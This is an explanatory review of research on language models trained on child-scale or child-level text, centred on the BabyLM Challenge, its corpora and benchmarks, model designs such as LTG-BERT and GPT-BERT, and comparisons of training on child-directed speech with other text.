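# Can language models trained only on small, child-level text become usefully competent?

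## What counts as child-scale data and as useful competence

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from the words around them. During training, it guesses a missing or upcoming word, and the training procedure then adjusts the model slightly to make the correct word more probable next time. The models behind today's chatbots train on trillions of words, most of them from the web. A smaller line of research asks how competent a model can become when trained on only as much language as a child encounters, or only on language simple enough for a child to follow. The best-known venue for this research is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023 and limits the training text to 10 million or 100 million words.

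Cognitive scientists want an artificial learner that they can fairly compare with a child, and university groups want experiments they can afford. Some people also hope that models trained on child-level text will be safer, because a model never trained on instructions for making a weapon may be harder to misuse than one trained on them and then trained to refuse. Whether these models serve any of these purposes depends on what they can do. Answers to that question vary a good deal, partly because "child-level" and "competent" each have several meanings.

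### How much language a child hears

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, compare the fewer than 100 million words an American child has encountered by the start of adolescence with the as many as 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. A token is a word or a piece of one. At those limits, Llama 3 was trained on 150,000 tokens for each word the child encountered.

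Counting a model's training data in tokens overstates the gap a little, since English text has more tokens than words. The psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, trained models on transcripts of family talk in which 24 million words became about 47 million tokens, or nearly two per word. At that rate, Llama 3's training text would hold under 8 trillion words, and its ratio to 100 million words would fall to about 77,000. The gap is close to five orders of magnitude either way. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) gives it as "three to four", but quotes the same 15 trillion and 100 million. The gap is ten times wider for a 10-million-word corpus.

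Estimates of how much language children receive vary widely. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an upper bound of about a million words a month and a lower bound, for children in homes with little talk, of about 100,000. By the age of five, a child would have received 60 million words at the higher rate or 6 million at the lower. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) gives a common interpretation of the two BabyLM dataset sizes, in which 10 million words corresponds to the first two to five years of life and 100 million to the years up to age 12. Under Frank's bounds, a child would receive 10 million words in anywhere from ten months to about eight years. At the lower rate, 100 million words would take more than 80 years. Frank also points out that children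 with far less input can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So 100 million words is a generous allowance for a childhood and should not be treated as the minimum that language learning requires.

Most of these estimates extrapolate from short recordings. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. The recordings yielded 2,000 to 6,000 hours of transcribed speech per infant. Some of that variation arose because some families took part for longer. The project also found that each household had its own stable vocabulary, which occasional sampling missed.

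### The vocabulary of training

For his 2026 experiments, Frank used GPT-2 Small, a design that OpenAI published in 2019. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-2 Small has 124 million. Frank started them at random values and trained the model to predict the next token in those 24 million words of family talk. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. He went through the text 20 times, and each full pass is called an epoch.

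The corpus in that experiment had 24 million words, but the model was trained on 480 million, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the larger quantity cumulative exposure. It matters when comparing a model with a child because a child may hear the same bedtime story thirty times, but does not hear everything said in early childhood twenty times. BabyLM now limits exposure as well as corpus size, normally to ten passes through the corpus.

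Researchers can test a pretrained model zero-shot, which means giving it a task without training it on that task. They can also fine-tune it first, which means training it further on examples of the task with the right answers. Large models are also capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters.

### Short, simple and clean are different things

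Calling a text child-level can mean that there is little of it, that its words and sentences are easy, or that someone has removed content unsuitable for children. A text can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a hundred million words of courtroom transcripts would be within BabyLM's word limit even though they weren't meant for children, while a trillion words of nursery stories would exceed it.

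Four kinds of text recur in this research. The official BabyLM corpus is a mixture of sources. CHILDES is an archive of transcribed conversations with young children. TinyStories is a collection of children's stories written by a large language model with a restricted vocabulary. Simplified web text is ordinary web text that a model has rewritten in plainer language.

| Text | How many words | How simple | Unsuitable material removed |
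|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM corpus | At most 10 million or 100 million | Mixed: talk to children and children's books, but also film subtitles and adult conversation | Only since 2026 |
| CHILDES | About 24 million in Frank's English selection | Mostly simple everyday speech | No separate screening |
| TinyStories | No child-scale limit | Very simple throughout | No separate screening, but the stories suit young children by design |
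| Simplified web text | No child-scale limit | Simple wording, adult subjects | Not by simplification itself |

The BabyLM row is the most likely to mislead. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the 100-million-word corpus, in which speech from CHILDES accounts for 28.4 million words and film subtitles for 21.8 million. Thamma and Heilbron judged that only about 40 percent of the corpus they used was child-directed or suitable for children. Trhlik and colleagues found a higher share of toxic sentences in the 2023 corpus than in a reconstruction of the training text for BERT, a Google model from 2018. The organisers responded with a detoxified version in 2026. Competitors may also use their own text, so the label "BabyLM model" guarantees very little about the training data beyond its word count.

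Results from one row therefore do not automatically apply to another. A fluent model trained on TinyStories is evidence about simple text, but leaves open how much a model can learn from 10 million words. If a BabyLM model knows nothing dangerous, the reason may be the small size of its corpus, since for three years nobody had cleaned the official one.

### Four tests and their chance scores

Most tests in this field check whether a model gives the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, so the model never has to answer a question in words. For a model that predicts each word from the words before it, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Models that predict missing words from both sides need a slightly different calculation for the same purpose.

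BLiMP tests grammar with minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. A pair might be "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 grammatical phenomena. Guessing scores 50 percent because every item has two options.

EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests basic knowledge of how things work. Each item has two contexts and two continuations, and the model has to match them up. For example, the model should give "There is water in the cup" a higher probability after "Mia filled the cup" than after "Mia emptied the cup". Because the continuation stays the same while the context changes, how common the sentence is in general doesn't affect the result. Chance accuracy is again 50 percent.

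Entity Tracking tests whether a model can follow which objects are in which box. A passage might put a key in Box 1 and a coin in Box 2, then move the key to Box 2; the model should favour the continuation in which Box 2 holds both. BabyLM's version has five candidate answers, so chance is 20 percent. According to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, some of the four wrong answers repeat what the box held earlier, some copy the contents of a neighbouring box or the result of the latest move, and some shuffle objects at random. Several of these are lures, so a model that relies on a shortcut can do worse than guessing. Among ten strong entries in the 10-million-word track in September 2026, Yang and colleagues report scores from 16.59 percent, which is below chance, to 29.40 percent, which is modestly above it.

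GLUE is a set of language tasks that researchers give to a model after fine-tuning. BabyLM uses seven tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. They include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, spotting paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A woman is playing the violin on stage" implies that a woman is making music. The chance score varies by task. Six tasks have two possible labels and one has three, so random guessing would average about 48 percent if all seven were scored by accuracy. Some are scored by F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Always giving the most common label can also beat random guessing. A GLUE score in the fifties or sixties is therefore less impressive than it looks. The score also reflects more than the child-scale corpus,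 because fine-tuning adds up to 10,000 labelled examples per task, many of them written by and for adults.

Some of the four tests are less reliable than others. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) relies mainly on BLiMP and a test of concept knowledge, and reports EWoK and Entity Tracking in a supplement because their scores appear noisier. A one-point difference on EWoK is therefore less reliable than the same difference on BLiMP.

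### Levels of competence

"Competent" needs the same unpacking as "child-level". Six levels are worth keeping apart:

1. Grammar. The model gives well-formed sentences a higher probability than ill-formed ones.
2. Coherent writing. It produces a paragraph or a story whose sentences belong together.
3. World knowledge. It has facts and common sense, for instance that a dropped glass tends to break.
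4. Reasoning. It combines several pieces of information to reach an answer that the text does not state.
5. Instruction following. It does what a request asks, including a request it has not met before.
6. Doing a job someone needs done. Its output is good enough, and reliably enough so, that a person with other tools to hand would still use it.

BLiMP tests grammar, EWoK tests world knowledge, and Entity Tracking tests a simple kind of reasoning. GLUE mixes several levels. None of them tests writing, and none comes close to testing the last level, which is what "useful" properly means.

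The order is rough. A narrow job may need only the lower levels. For example, a program that flags ungrammatical sentences could be useful without any knowledge of everyday facts, such as that glass breaks. But the evidence shows that a good score at one level does not imply ability at the next.

Part of the reason is that if nearby words are usually enough to make a correct prediction, training puts little pressure on a model to use earlier text. Yang and colleagues imagine a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that has learned only that keys and drawers go together will predict many ordinary sentences correctly, but will still place the key in the drawer. Grammar suffers less because the word that determines a verb's form is often only a few words away.

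Judging sentences also differs from producing them. On a minimal pair, a model only compares two finished sentences, but to write a story it must make hundreds of successive choices, and each bad one becomes part of the context for the rest. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026) trained models on child-directed speech, on the BabyLM corpus and on educational web pages, then tested both comprehension and the completion of common sentence frames, and found that the two abilities clearly diverged.

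A model can also have near-human grammar but do less well on broader language tasks and be unable to follow a prompt. In the 2025 competition, Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but fell short of it, and of people, on GLUE. They had also hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompts, but gave up because these models did not show robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 25 to 50 times the number of words in the larger BabyLM corpus.

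### What a child has besides words

A child who has heard 10 million words has had much more than those words to draw on, and Frank's 2023 article lists the main candidates. Children see, hear, touch and taste the things people talk about, so they can hear the word "cup" while looking at or holding one. They can also act and see the results, for example by pushing the cup off the table. Much of the speech they hear comes from conversations they take part in, with adults who often simplify what they say. Evolution may also have given infants some grasp of objects and other people before they hear any words.

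A text-only model has none of this. Wilcox and colleagues note that during pretraining it observes language passively and cannot benefit from interaction. It has one advantage over the infant because it receives words already separated, while the infant has to find them in a continuous stream of sound.

A child and a model that have received the same number of words have therefore not had the same experience, which makes the model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. If a model learns some piece of grammar from 100 million words, text alone was enough, at least for that kind of learner. But if it fails at something a four-year-old can do, such as knowing which way water pours, it may have needed either more text or physical experience with cups and water.

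## The BabyLM Challenge: what models learn from 100 million words

BabyLM supplies most of the evidence on how much a model can learn from this little text. Entrants submitted 162 models in 2023 and 32 in 2025. Each year, all the models had the same word limits and the same tests, so the results show which ideas helped and how well the best models performed.

### Rules and corpus

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes the three tracks of the first edition. Strict allowed 100 million words of text and Strict-Small allowed 10 million. Loose allowed 100 million words plus any amount of non-language material, such as images or music. The word limit also covered any helper model, so entrants could not use a large model already trained on web text. The organisers based the 100-million-word limit on day-long recordings suggesting that children are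 exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year. That adds up to between 24 and 84 million words by the age of 12, which they rounded up to 100 million.

In 2023, entrants to Strict and Strict-Small had to use the organisers' corpus but could train on it as many times as they liked. Entrants may now assemble their own text, but in 2025 the organisers capped total exposure, counting repeats, at 100 million words for Strict-Small and a billion for the other tracks. Both caps allow ten passes through a corpus of the maximum size. Charpentier and colleagues explain that children do not go through the same input hundreds of times, and that extra passes had raised scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power.

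The official 100-million-word corpus has also changed a good deal. The figures below are in millions of words.

| Source | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES (talk to children) | 4.2 | 29 |
| Children's books (two collections) | 8.8 | none |
| Project Gutenberg (older books; only children's stories in 2025) | 9.5 | 26 |
| Film subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none |
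| British National Corpus, dialogue only | 8.2 | 8 |
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 1.2 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15 |

In 2023, transcribed or scripted speech made up about 56 percent of the corpus, but CHILDES made up only about 5 percent. By 2025, CHILDES was the largest source.

The mixture of text affects the scores. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of the 2026 BabyLM corpus with models trained on the same amount of text from Britannica. The BabyLM models scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP, the grammar test, and 17 to 22 points lower on Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can track which objects are in which box. Both gaps appeared in each of two training runs with different random seeds. A BabyLM model's failures to track objects may therefore be partly due to the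 kind of text it learned from, and not only the amount.

### How LTG-BERT works

The top two entries in the 2023 Strict track, ELC-BERT and Boot-BERT, both built on LTG-BERT. David Samuel and colleagues had designed this revision of Google's BERT earlier that year for training on the 100-million-word British National Corpus.

A model of this type splits a sentence into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, the model computes a score for every pair of positions and uses the scores to mix information between them, so the vector for "it" can draw on the vector for "key" six words earlier. In the feed-forward step, the model transforms each vector separately. Training hides some tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides.

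LTG-BERT combines four changes to this recipe:

1. Extra normalisation. The model rescales its vectors at more points in each layer, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control during training.
2. Gated feed-forward steps. The model computes two versions of each transformed vector and multiplies them together, number by number. One version acts as a set of valves that let parts of the other through.
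3. Disentangled attention. Ordinary BERT adds a word's position to its vector at the start, which blends what the word is with where it is. LTG-BERT keeps the two apart and computes attention scores from both the words themselves and the distance between them.
4. Scaled starting values. The random numbers from which training begins are set on a scale that suits a deep stack of layers.

In ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers below it, whereas a layer in an ordinary stack receives only the output of the layer just below. Training sets the weights, and each layer has its own set. If *h*₀ is the initial representation and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, the input to layer *n* is *a*₀*h*₀ + *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ₋₁*h*ₙ₋₁.

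None of these changes imitates anything about a child. The four in LTG-BERT came from general research on improving the training of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and GPT. ELC-BERT won both Strict and Strict-Small. It scored 0.74 overall in the Strict track, against 0.60 for the organisers' best baseline, an ordinary 125-million-parameter model. Warstadt and colleagues credit much of this success to LTG-BERT itself, because the entrants' own comparison models already did well without the later additions.

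The winning team, however, went through the Strict corpus more than 450 times and the Strict-Small corpus more than 2,000 times, while the baselines made 20 passes. At 98 million words a pass, 450 passes come to about 44 billion words. The winner processed roughly as many training samples as the original BERT, from a corpus about 3 percent as large. The result shows that 100 million words of text, repeated many times, can support a strong model, but not that a model can learn as much with only about as many repetitions as a child would hear. It is also unclear how much of the result was due to the model's design and how much to repetition.

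Some less demanding changes also helped. Several teams did better after cutting the text into single sentences or short passages. Others used distillation, training a small model to imitate the predictions of another model trained on the same limited corpus. The winner of the Loose track, Contextualizer, joined chunks of text from different contexts into new training passages and repeated this 40 times. This worked better than 40 ordinary passes through the same text.

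### Did 100 million words match Llama 2?

The competition is probably best known for the claim in the abstract of its 2023 findings that the winning LTG-BERT entries "outperformed models trained on trillions of words." This refers mainly to Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The organisers also tested the original RoBERTa-base, a BERT-style model from 2019 trained on a far larger corpus than BabyLM's.

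| Test | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | None |
| BLiMP supplement | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | None |
| MSGS | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 | All three models |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 | Not Llama 2, which got examples in its prompt |
| Weighted total | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | |

ELC-BERT therefore beat Llama 2 on three of the four tests. It led by one point on BLiMP and by two on the supplement, which consists of further minimal pairs about dialogue and questions. One part, for example, tests whether a model prefers a reply starting with "You" after a question beginning "Can I".

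The Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) tests which of two rules a model learns when its training examples fit both. For example, "The big dog barked" might have the label 1 and "A dog barked" the label 0. The label could depend on the word "the", a surface feature, or on the presence of an adjective, a grammatical feature. After fine-tuning on many such examples, the model labels sentences that separate the two rules, such as "A big dog barked". A score of 1 means that it always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means that it always followed the surface rule.

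MSGS also decided the overall result. It counts for 20 percent of the total, so ELC-BERT's 0.21 lead on it added about 4 points, more than its overall 3-point lead over Llama 2. Llama 2 scored slightly higher on the other tests combined, at the same weights. ELC-BERT's MSGS score is still a real achievement, since RoBERTa-type models in earlier work needed more than a billion words before they preferred grammatical rules at all. But it reflects that particular model rather than child-scale training in general, since the second- and third-placed Strict entries scored 0.28 and 0.25 on MSGS, about the same as Llama 2.

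On GLUE, the only test of broader language understanding in the set, the small model scored 6 points below Llama 2, even though only the small model was fine-tuned. When the organisers prompted their own baseline models on these tasks, the scores were often no better than chance.

Two features of the set-up also favoured the small models. First, the organisers removed any test item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. That is sensible for a test of grammar rather than vocabulary, but it meant that Llama 2 got no credit for the many words it knew and the small models did not. Second, BLiMP hardly distinguishes between strong models. RoBERTa-base, a much weaker model with well under a hundredth of Llama 2's parameters, beat it by 3 points. A small model that matches Llama 2 on BLiMP may therefore still be much worse at other tasks.

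A model trained repeatedly on 100 million words can recognise well-formed English sentences about as reliably as a model trained on trillions. On BLiMP, the best entry scored only about 3 points below people, and the organisers argue that such scores reflect real grammatical generalisations. This is a striking result for the study of language learning, but these models are still far from matching Llama 2 in general.

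### GPT-BERT

LTG-BERT and its descendants are good at judging text but awkward for writing it, because they learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. A GPT-type model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and can write by doing this repeatedly. GPT-BERT, which Charpentier and Samuel entered in the 2024 challenge, trains one network on both tasks.

The obstacle is that the two tasks normally make their predictions at different positions. Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A BERT-type model receives it with "sat" hidden and predicts the missing word at the third position. A GPT-type model receives only "The cat" and predicts the third word at the second position. GPT-BERT shifts the first task by one place, so that the prediction for a hidden third word also comes from the second position. Each position now predicts the word that follows it in both tasks,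 so the same parameters can serve for both. The tasks differ only in the text the model can use, which is the whole passage except the hidden words in the first task and only the preceding words in the second.

The rest of the network follows LTG-BERT. The hybrid is attractive when text is scarce because the model can learn from the same sentence in two ways. In next-word prediction, it makes a prediction at every position, whereas in gap-filling it makes fewer predictions but has more context for each.

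GPT-BERT won in 2024, but *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that the GPT-BERT team had also adjusted their training data, so the win was not a clean test of the hybrid objective. The organisers' own versions from 2025 are more informative, because all of them used the official corpus and ten passes. The exact mixture made little difference to their scores. When trained on 100 million words and tested with access to the text on both sides of a word, the version with 15 parts gap-filling to one part next-word prediction averaged 63.0 on the language tests, the reverse mixture averaged 62.0, and equal shares averaged 62.7.

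The organisers' scoring method made more difference. When the same three networks had to process text from left to right, their averages fell to 57.8, 60.2 and 60.1. Llama 2 can only work from left to right, so some of the small models' success in comparisons with it may come from having access to the whole sentence at once.

### Why starting with easy text mostly failed

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones, and many entrants tried training their models in a similar order. This approach, called curriculum learning, was the most popular in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams used it. Some sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity. Others ordered whole sources from easy to hard, or enlarged the model's vocabulary as it learned. Most of these attempts brought no consistent gain. The CLIMB team tested many kinds of curriculum against careful controls, found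 no widespread improvement, and won an award for the negative result.

Repetition may partly explain this, since the order of sentences hardly matters if a model goes through the corpus hundreds of times. But it cannot fully explain it, because in 2025, when models were limited to ten passes, curriculum learning was again the most popular approach and still did worse than changes to the network's design or the training task.

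A more likely reason is that text can be easy for a child without being useful for a network. Short, common sentences make few demands on a child's memory, but a transformer can easily process a 30-word sentence, and a long run of easy examples may teach it less. The methods that did well in 2025 fit this explanation. AMLM, which won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track, checks which words the model predicts worst and hides those more often. The GPT-BERT baselines begin with 30 percent of the words hidden and end with 15 percent, so the gap-filling gets easier during training, which is the opposite of a curriculum.

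Curricula still have some support, however. The same baselines use a curriculum of a kind, moving from passages of 128 tokens to passages of 512. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a curriculum slightly lowered one model's accuracy on BLiMP but raised its score on the BLiMP supplement by 8.5 points.

### The 2025 results

Charpentier and colleagues report each model's average score across the language tests. The GPT-BERT figures below come from scoring with the text on both sides of a word visible.

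| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, equal shares | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly gap-filling | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winner of the track on language tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

AMLM beat the best baseline by a point in the 10-million-word track, but no entry beat the best baseline in the 100-million-word track. The winner of the larger track, Simple Diffusion, learns to restore text with varying amounts missing. It scored more than 4 points below GPT-BERT, the previous year's design, and only a tenth of a point above the winner of the 10-million-word track. Only four teams entered the larger track, so the failure to beat the baseline may be due as much to the small number of entrants as to the limits of the method.

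In the same table, ten times as much text raised the GPT-2 baseline's score by 6.3 points, while replacing it with GPT-BERT on the same text raised the score by 7 to 8. A GPT-BERT with about a quarter of the parameters, trained on 10 million words, even beat a GPT-2 trained on 100 million. Some of GPT-BERT's advantage probably comes from better settings, since the organisers call their GPT-2 a naive baseline and trained it at a much lower learning rate, which made each adjustment to its parameters smaller. Whether the gain comes from design or settings, the standard recipe misses much of what a model can learn from a small corpus.

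The results on individual tests were less encouraging. Some models in the Strict track, and in a new track that allowed feedback from a teacher model, nearly matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but not on GLUE. Scores on EWoK, the test of everyday knowledge, were mostly between 50 and 55 percent, little better than guessing. In 2023 Warstadt and colleagues had expected human-level results "very soon, possibly within the next few years," but two years later that looked plausible for little besides minimal pairs.

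Entrants in 2025 also had to submit copies of their models from different points in training, which shows when each ability appeared. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, rose steadily with the number of words. The ability to form past tenses of invented verbs, as people might turn "veed" into "veeded" or "ved", did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words of exposure and then began to improve. Entity Tracking scores started high, dropped and partly recovered. A model may therefore improve at grammar while making no progress, or getting worse, at other tasks.

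A separate prize went to the most human-like model, which the organisers judged by how well its predictions matched people's reading times, the ages at which children learn words and people's choices about invented words. CLASS-IT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, won in the Strict track with a score of 20.4, although the best GPT-BERT baseline scored 26.5. In the 10-million-word track, MoEP, which divides its network into specialised modules, scored 31.5, against 19.8 for the best baseline. It did particularly well at matching the ages at which children learn words.

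### 2026 and other languages

The fourth edition of the BabyLM Challenge kept the limit of ten passes and added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. It now allows images and feedback from a teacher model in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks, instead of giving each its own track. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for papers, scheduled the workshop for the last week of October in Budapest. The 2026 scores that follow come from the leaderboard and entrants' own figures before that workshop, and are not official final results.

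*Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) reports that the best BLiMP score in the English Strict track was 80.75 percent on 6 May, early in the competition and about two months before the planned deadline. By the time the paper on relational attention came out in September, one of its models had the track's highest score on EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge, at 59.54 percent. That was about one point above the best score in 2024, 58.4 percent, although the newer model was limited to ten passes over its training text.

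Models trained on 10 million words made almost no progress on EWoK. On 21 July, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) recorded 50.63 percent for the official GPT-2 baseline and 49.49 for a GPT-BERT baseline, so neither was usefully better than guessing. On BLiMP, which tests grammar, they scored 65.23 and 71.66. The paper's own model, which reused its layers several times instead of adding more, scored 71.19 on BLiMP with only 12 million parameters, so learning grammar to this level evidently requires neither much text nor a large network.

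All of this concerns English, which has few word endings and a fairly fixed word order. *BabyBabelLM* (2026) makes it possible to check other languages by providing collections of child-appropriate text in 45 of them. Each collection is meant to match the content of 100 million English words. The number of words required varies by language, so the multilingual track adjusts its limits accordingly.

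The early results resemble the English ones. In the May snapshot, the best scores on the Dutch and Chinese counterparts of BLiMP were 81.70 and 78.60 percent, from models trained on 50 million words. Each language has its own test, so the higher Dutch score doesn't mean Dutch is easier to learn than Chinese. One entrant's model card on FriendliAI, a hosting service, lists 92.4 percent for Dutch grammar but about 57 percent in all three languages on MNLI, a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another. The card puts the model's overall average at roughly 45 to 47, against 38.86 for the best baseline.

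A separate competition for Chinese drew 18 teams. The winner of its language-understanding track scored 60.99, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). Among the top entries, one used the Chinese writing system, another built representations aligned with brain data, and a third trained a compact model on a curriculum.

### How deep the grammar goes

A model can learn to pick the better of two sentences without learning much about whether a sentence is acceptable on its own. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained a French model on 92 million words, and it chose the acceptable sentence in 86 percent of the minimal pairs in a test of Quebec French. They then fine-tuned it to judge sentences one at a time, which is closer to what a person does when proofreading. It was right 69.7 percent of the time, but 69.5 percent of the sentences were acceptable, so calling every sentence acceptable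 would have done about as well. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.13. BERT scores 0.52 on a similar English test.

Filler-gap sentences are a harder test of the grammar itself. In "I know what the guest broke yesterday", the word "what" is the filler, and the gap is after "broke", where the object would normally go. The sentence is ungrammatical if either is missing, as in "I know that the guest broke yesterday" (no filler) and "I know what the guest broke the vase yesterday" (no gap). Any number of words can separate the filler from the gap, so a model cannot rely on familiar pairs of neighbouring words.

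Researchers measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, which is high when the word is unexpected. They compare surprisal across the four combinations of filler and gap. If the model has learned the dependency, "what" should make a gap less surprising and a filled object position more surprising. Adding the two effects gives a single score, and a score near zero means the model treats "what" and "that" alike.

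In 2025, such tests on four GPT-2 models trained on BabyLM text, two of them strong competition entries, showed that the models had partly learned filler-gap dependencies but often failed to carry them over from one type of sentence to another. The models were also not fully sensitive to islands, which are phrases that cannot contain the gap for a filler outside them. For example, English speakers reject "I know what the guest left because the dog broke" because the gap after "broke" is inside the "because" clause. A model will accept the sentence if it has learned only that "what" makes a missing object likely later.

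Models from the 2024 BabyLM competition could tell apart constructions that look identical, and those that did this better also tended to score higher on the BabyLM tests. So BabyLM models' failures with fillers and gaps don't show that they learned only word sequences. They probably learned many separate patterns, some quite abstract, but did not combine them into the general rule that a linguist would write down. Researchers disagree about whether children have such a rule at the same age or also build it up one construction at a time.

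A paper by Raha Askari and colleagues that won an award in 2025 examined Gricean maxims, the unspoken rules of conversation such as being relevant and saying no more than necessary. Charpentier and colleagues report its finding that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at telling replies that follow these rules from replies that break them.

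## Models trained on speech to children

The BabyLM corpus mixes several kinds of text, so a BabyLM score doesn't show which kind a model learned most from. Some research groups have therefore trained models on speech to children alone and compared them with models trained on the same number of words of adult writing, to find out whether speech to children is better training text. Researchers who study how children learn language have long assumed that such speech suits children, since the sentences are short and adults repeat themselves a lot. But repetitive text contains fewer different examples for a network to learn from.

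### What CHILDES contains

Nearly all of these comparisons use CHILDES. Most of its transcripts record casual talk at home, and some record laboratory activities such as reading a book together. The English part contains about 29 million words from 11,000 conversations, including the children's own speech, according to *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024). About 90 percent of those words come from conversations with children aged two to five.

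Räsänen and Kocharov (2024), in *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech*, counted only the speech of mothers and fathers in the North American recordings. They found 3.82 million words in 862,992 utterances, an average of 4.4 words per utterance. A typical utterance is about as long as "You need a spoon", which an adult said to a young child in a separate set of recordings. Utterance length, vocabulary range and the balance of nouns and verbs all changed with the child's age.

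Other selections from CHILDES average a little over six words per utterance. One of them is the English sample that Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, matched with 4.3 million words of Wikipedia:

| | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 6 words | 25 words |
| Different words in the whole sample | Roughly 20,000 | Roughly 110,000 |
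| Different three-word sequences, as a share of all such sequences | 28% | 68% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | About 40% | At most about 1% |

### BabyBERTa

The claim that speech to children is unusually good training text goes back to *BabyBERTa*, by Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021). They trained a small version of RoBERTa, with about 8 million parameters, on 5 million words of American speech to children aged one to six. They also wrote Zorro, a grammar test of minimal pairs like those in BLiMP, using only words from the small model's vocabulary. BabyBERTa chose the grammatical sentence in 80.5 percent of pairs. The original RoBERTa-base scored 81.0 percent, with about 15 times as many parameters and 6,000 times as many words of training text.

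Most of BabyBERTa's success came from one change to its training. In ordinary gap-filling, about one in ten of the words the model has to predict stays visible, so the model can copy the answer. Huebner and colleagues hid every word the model had to predict, which raised the score from 56.4 to 80.5 percent.

However, the near-tie with RoBERTa depends on how Huebner and colleagues scored the models. They gave each model the complete sentence, with nothing hidden, and added up its prediction errors at each position. This puts a model that has learned to copy visible words at a disadvantage, because its errors reveal little about the grammar. When they instead hid each word in turn and scored the model's prediction for it, RoBERTa rose to 90.2 percent and BabyBERTa averaged 78.0. A BabyBERTa trained in the ordinary way reached 77.6, so most of the apparent gain from the new training method also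 disappeared. Huebner and colleagues prefer the first method because people also judge whole sentences. The second seems a fairer measure of what each model knows, since it uses the kind of input they all trained on.

Training the same model on similar amounts of different kinds of text tests the effect of the text more directly. BabyBERTa averaged 77.2 percent on Zorro after training on CHILDES and 73.0 percent after training on Wikipedia. It did best, at 79.0 percent, after training on news articles that professional writers had simplified for schoolchildren, so simple writing worked at least as well as speech.

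Huebner and colleagues also found some evidence that it helps to train a model on speech to children first. A model trained on CHILDES and then on the simplified news scored 80.3 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for the reverse order. When they used Wikipedia in place of CHILDES, the order made no significant difference. But training on text in a fixed order gave worse results overall than shuffling it.

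### Comparisons with other text

Feng and colleagues trained standard GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, with about 125 million parameters, on much larger samples of about 29 million words each. One of their five texts was TinyDialogues, a collection of conversations about children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15 that GPT-4 wrote for them. Besides Zorro, they used a word-similarity test, which compares how a model and people judge the similarity of word pairs. A score of 1 would mean that the model and people rank the pairs identically, and a score of 0 would mean that their rankings show no agreement.

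| Training text | GPT-2, Zorro | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, Zorro | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
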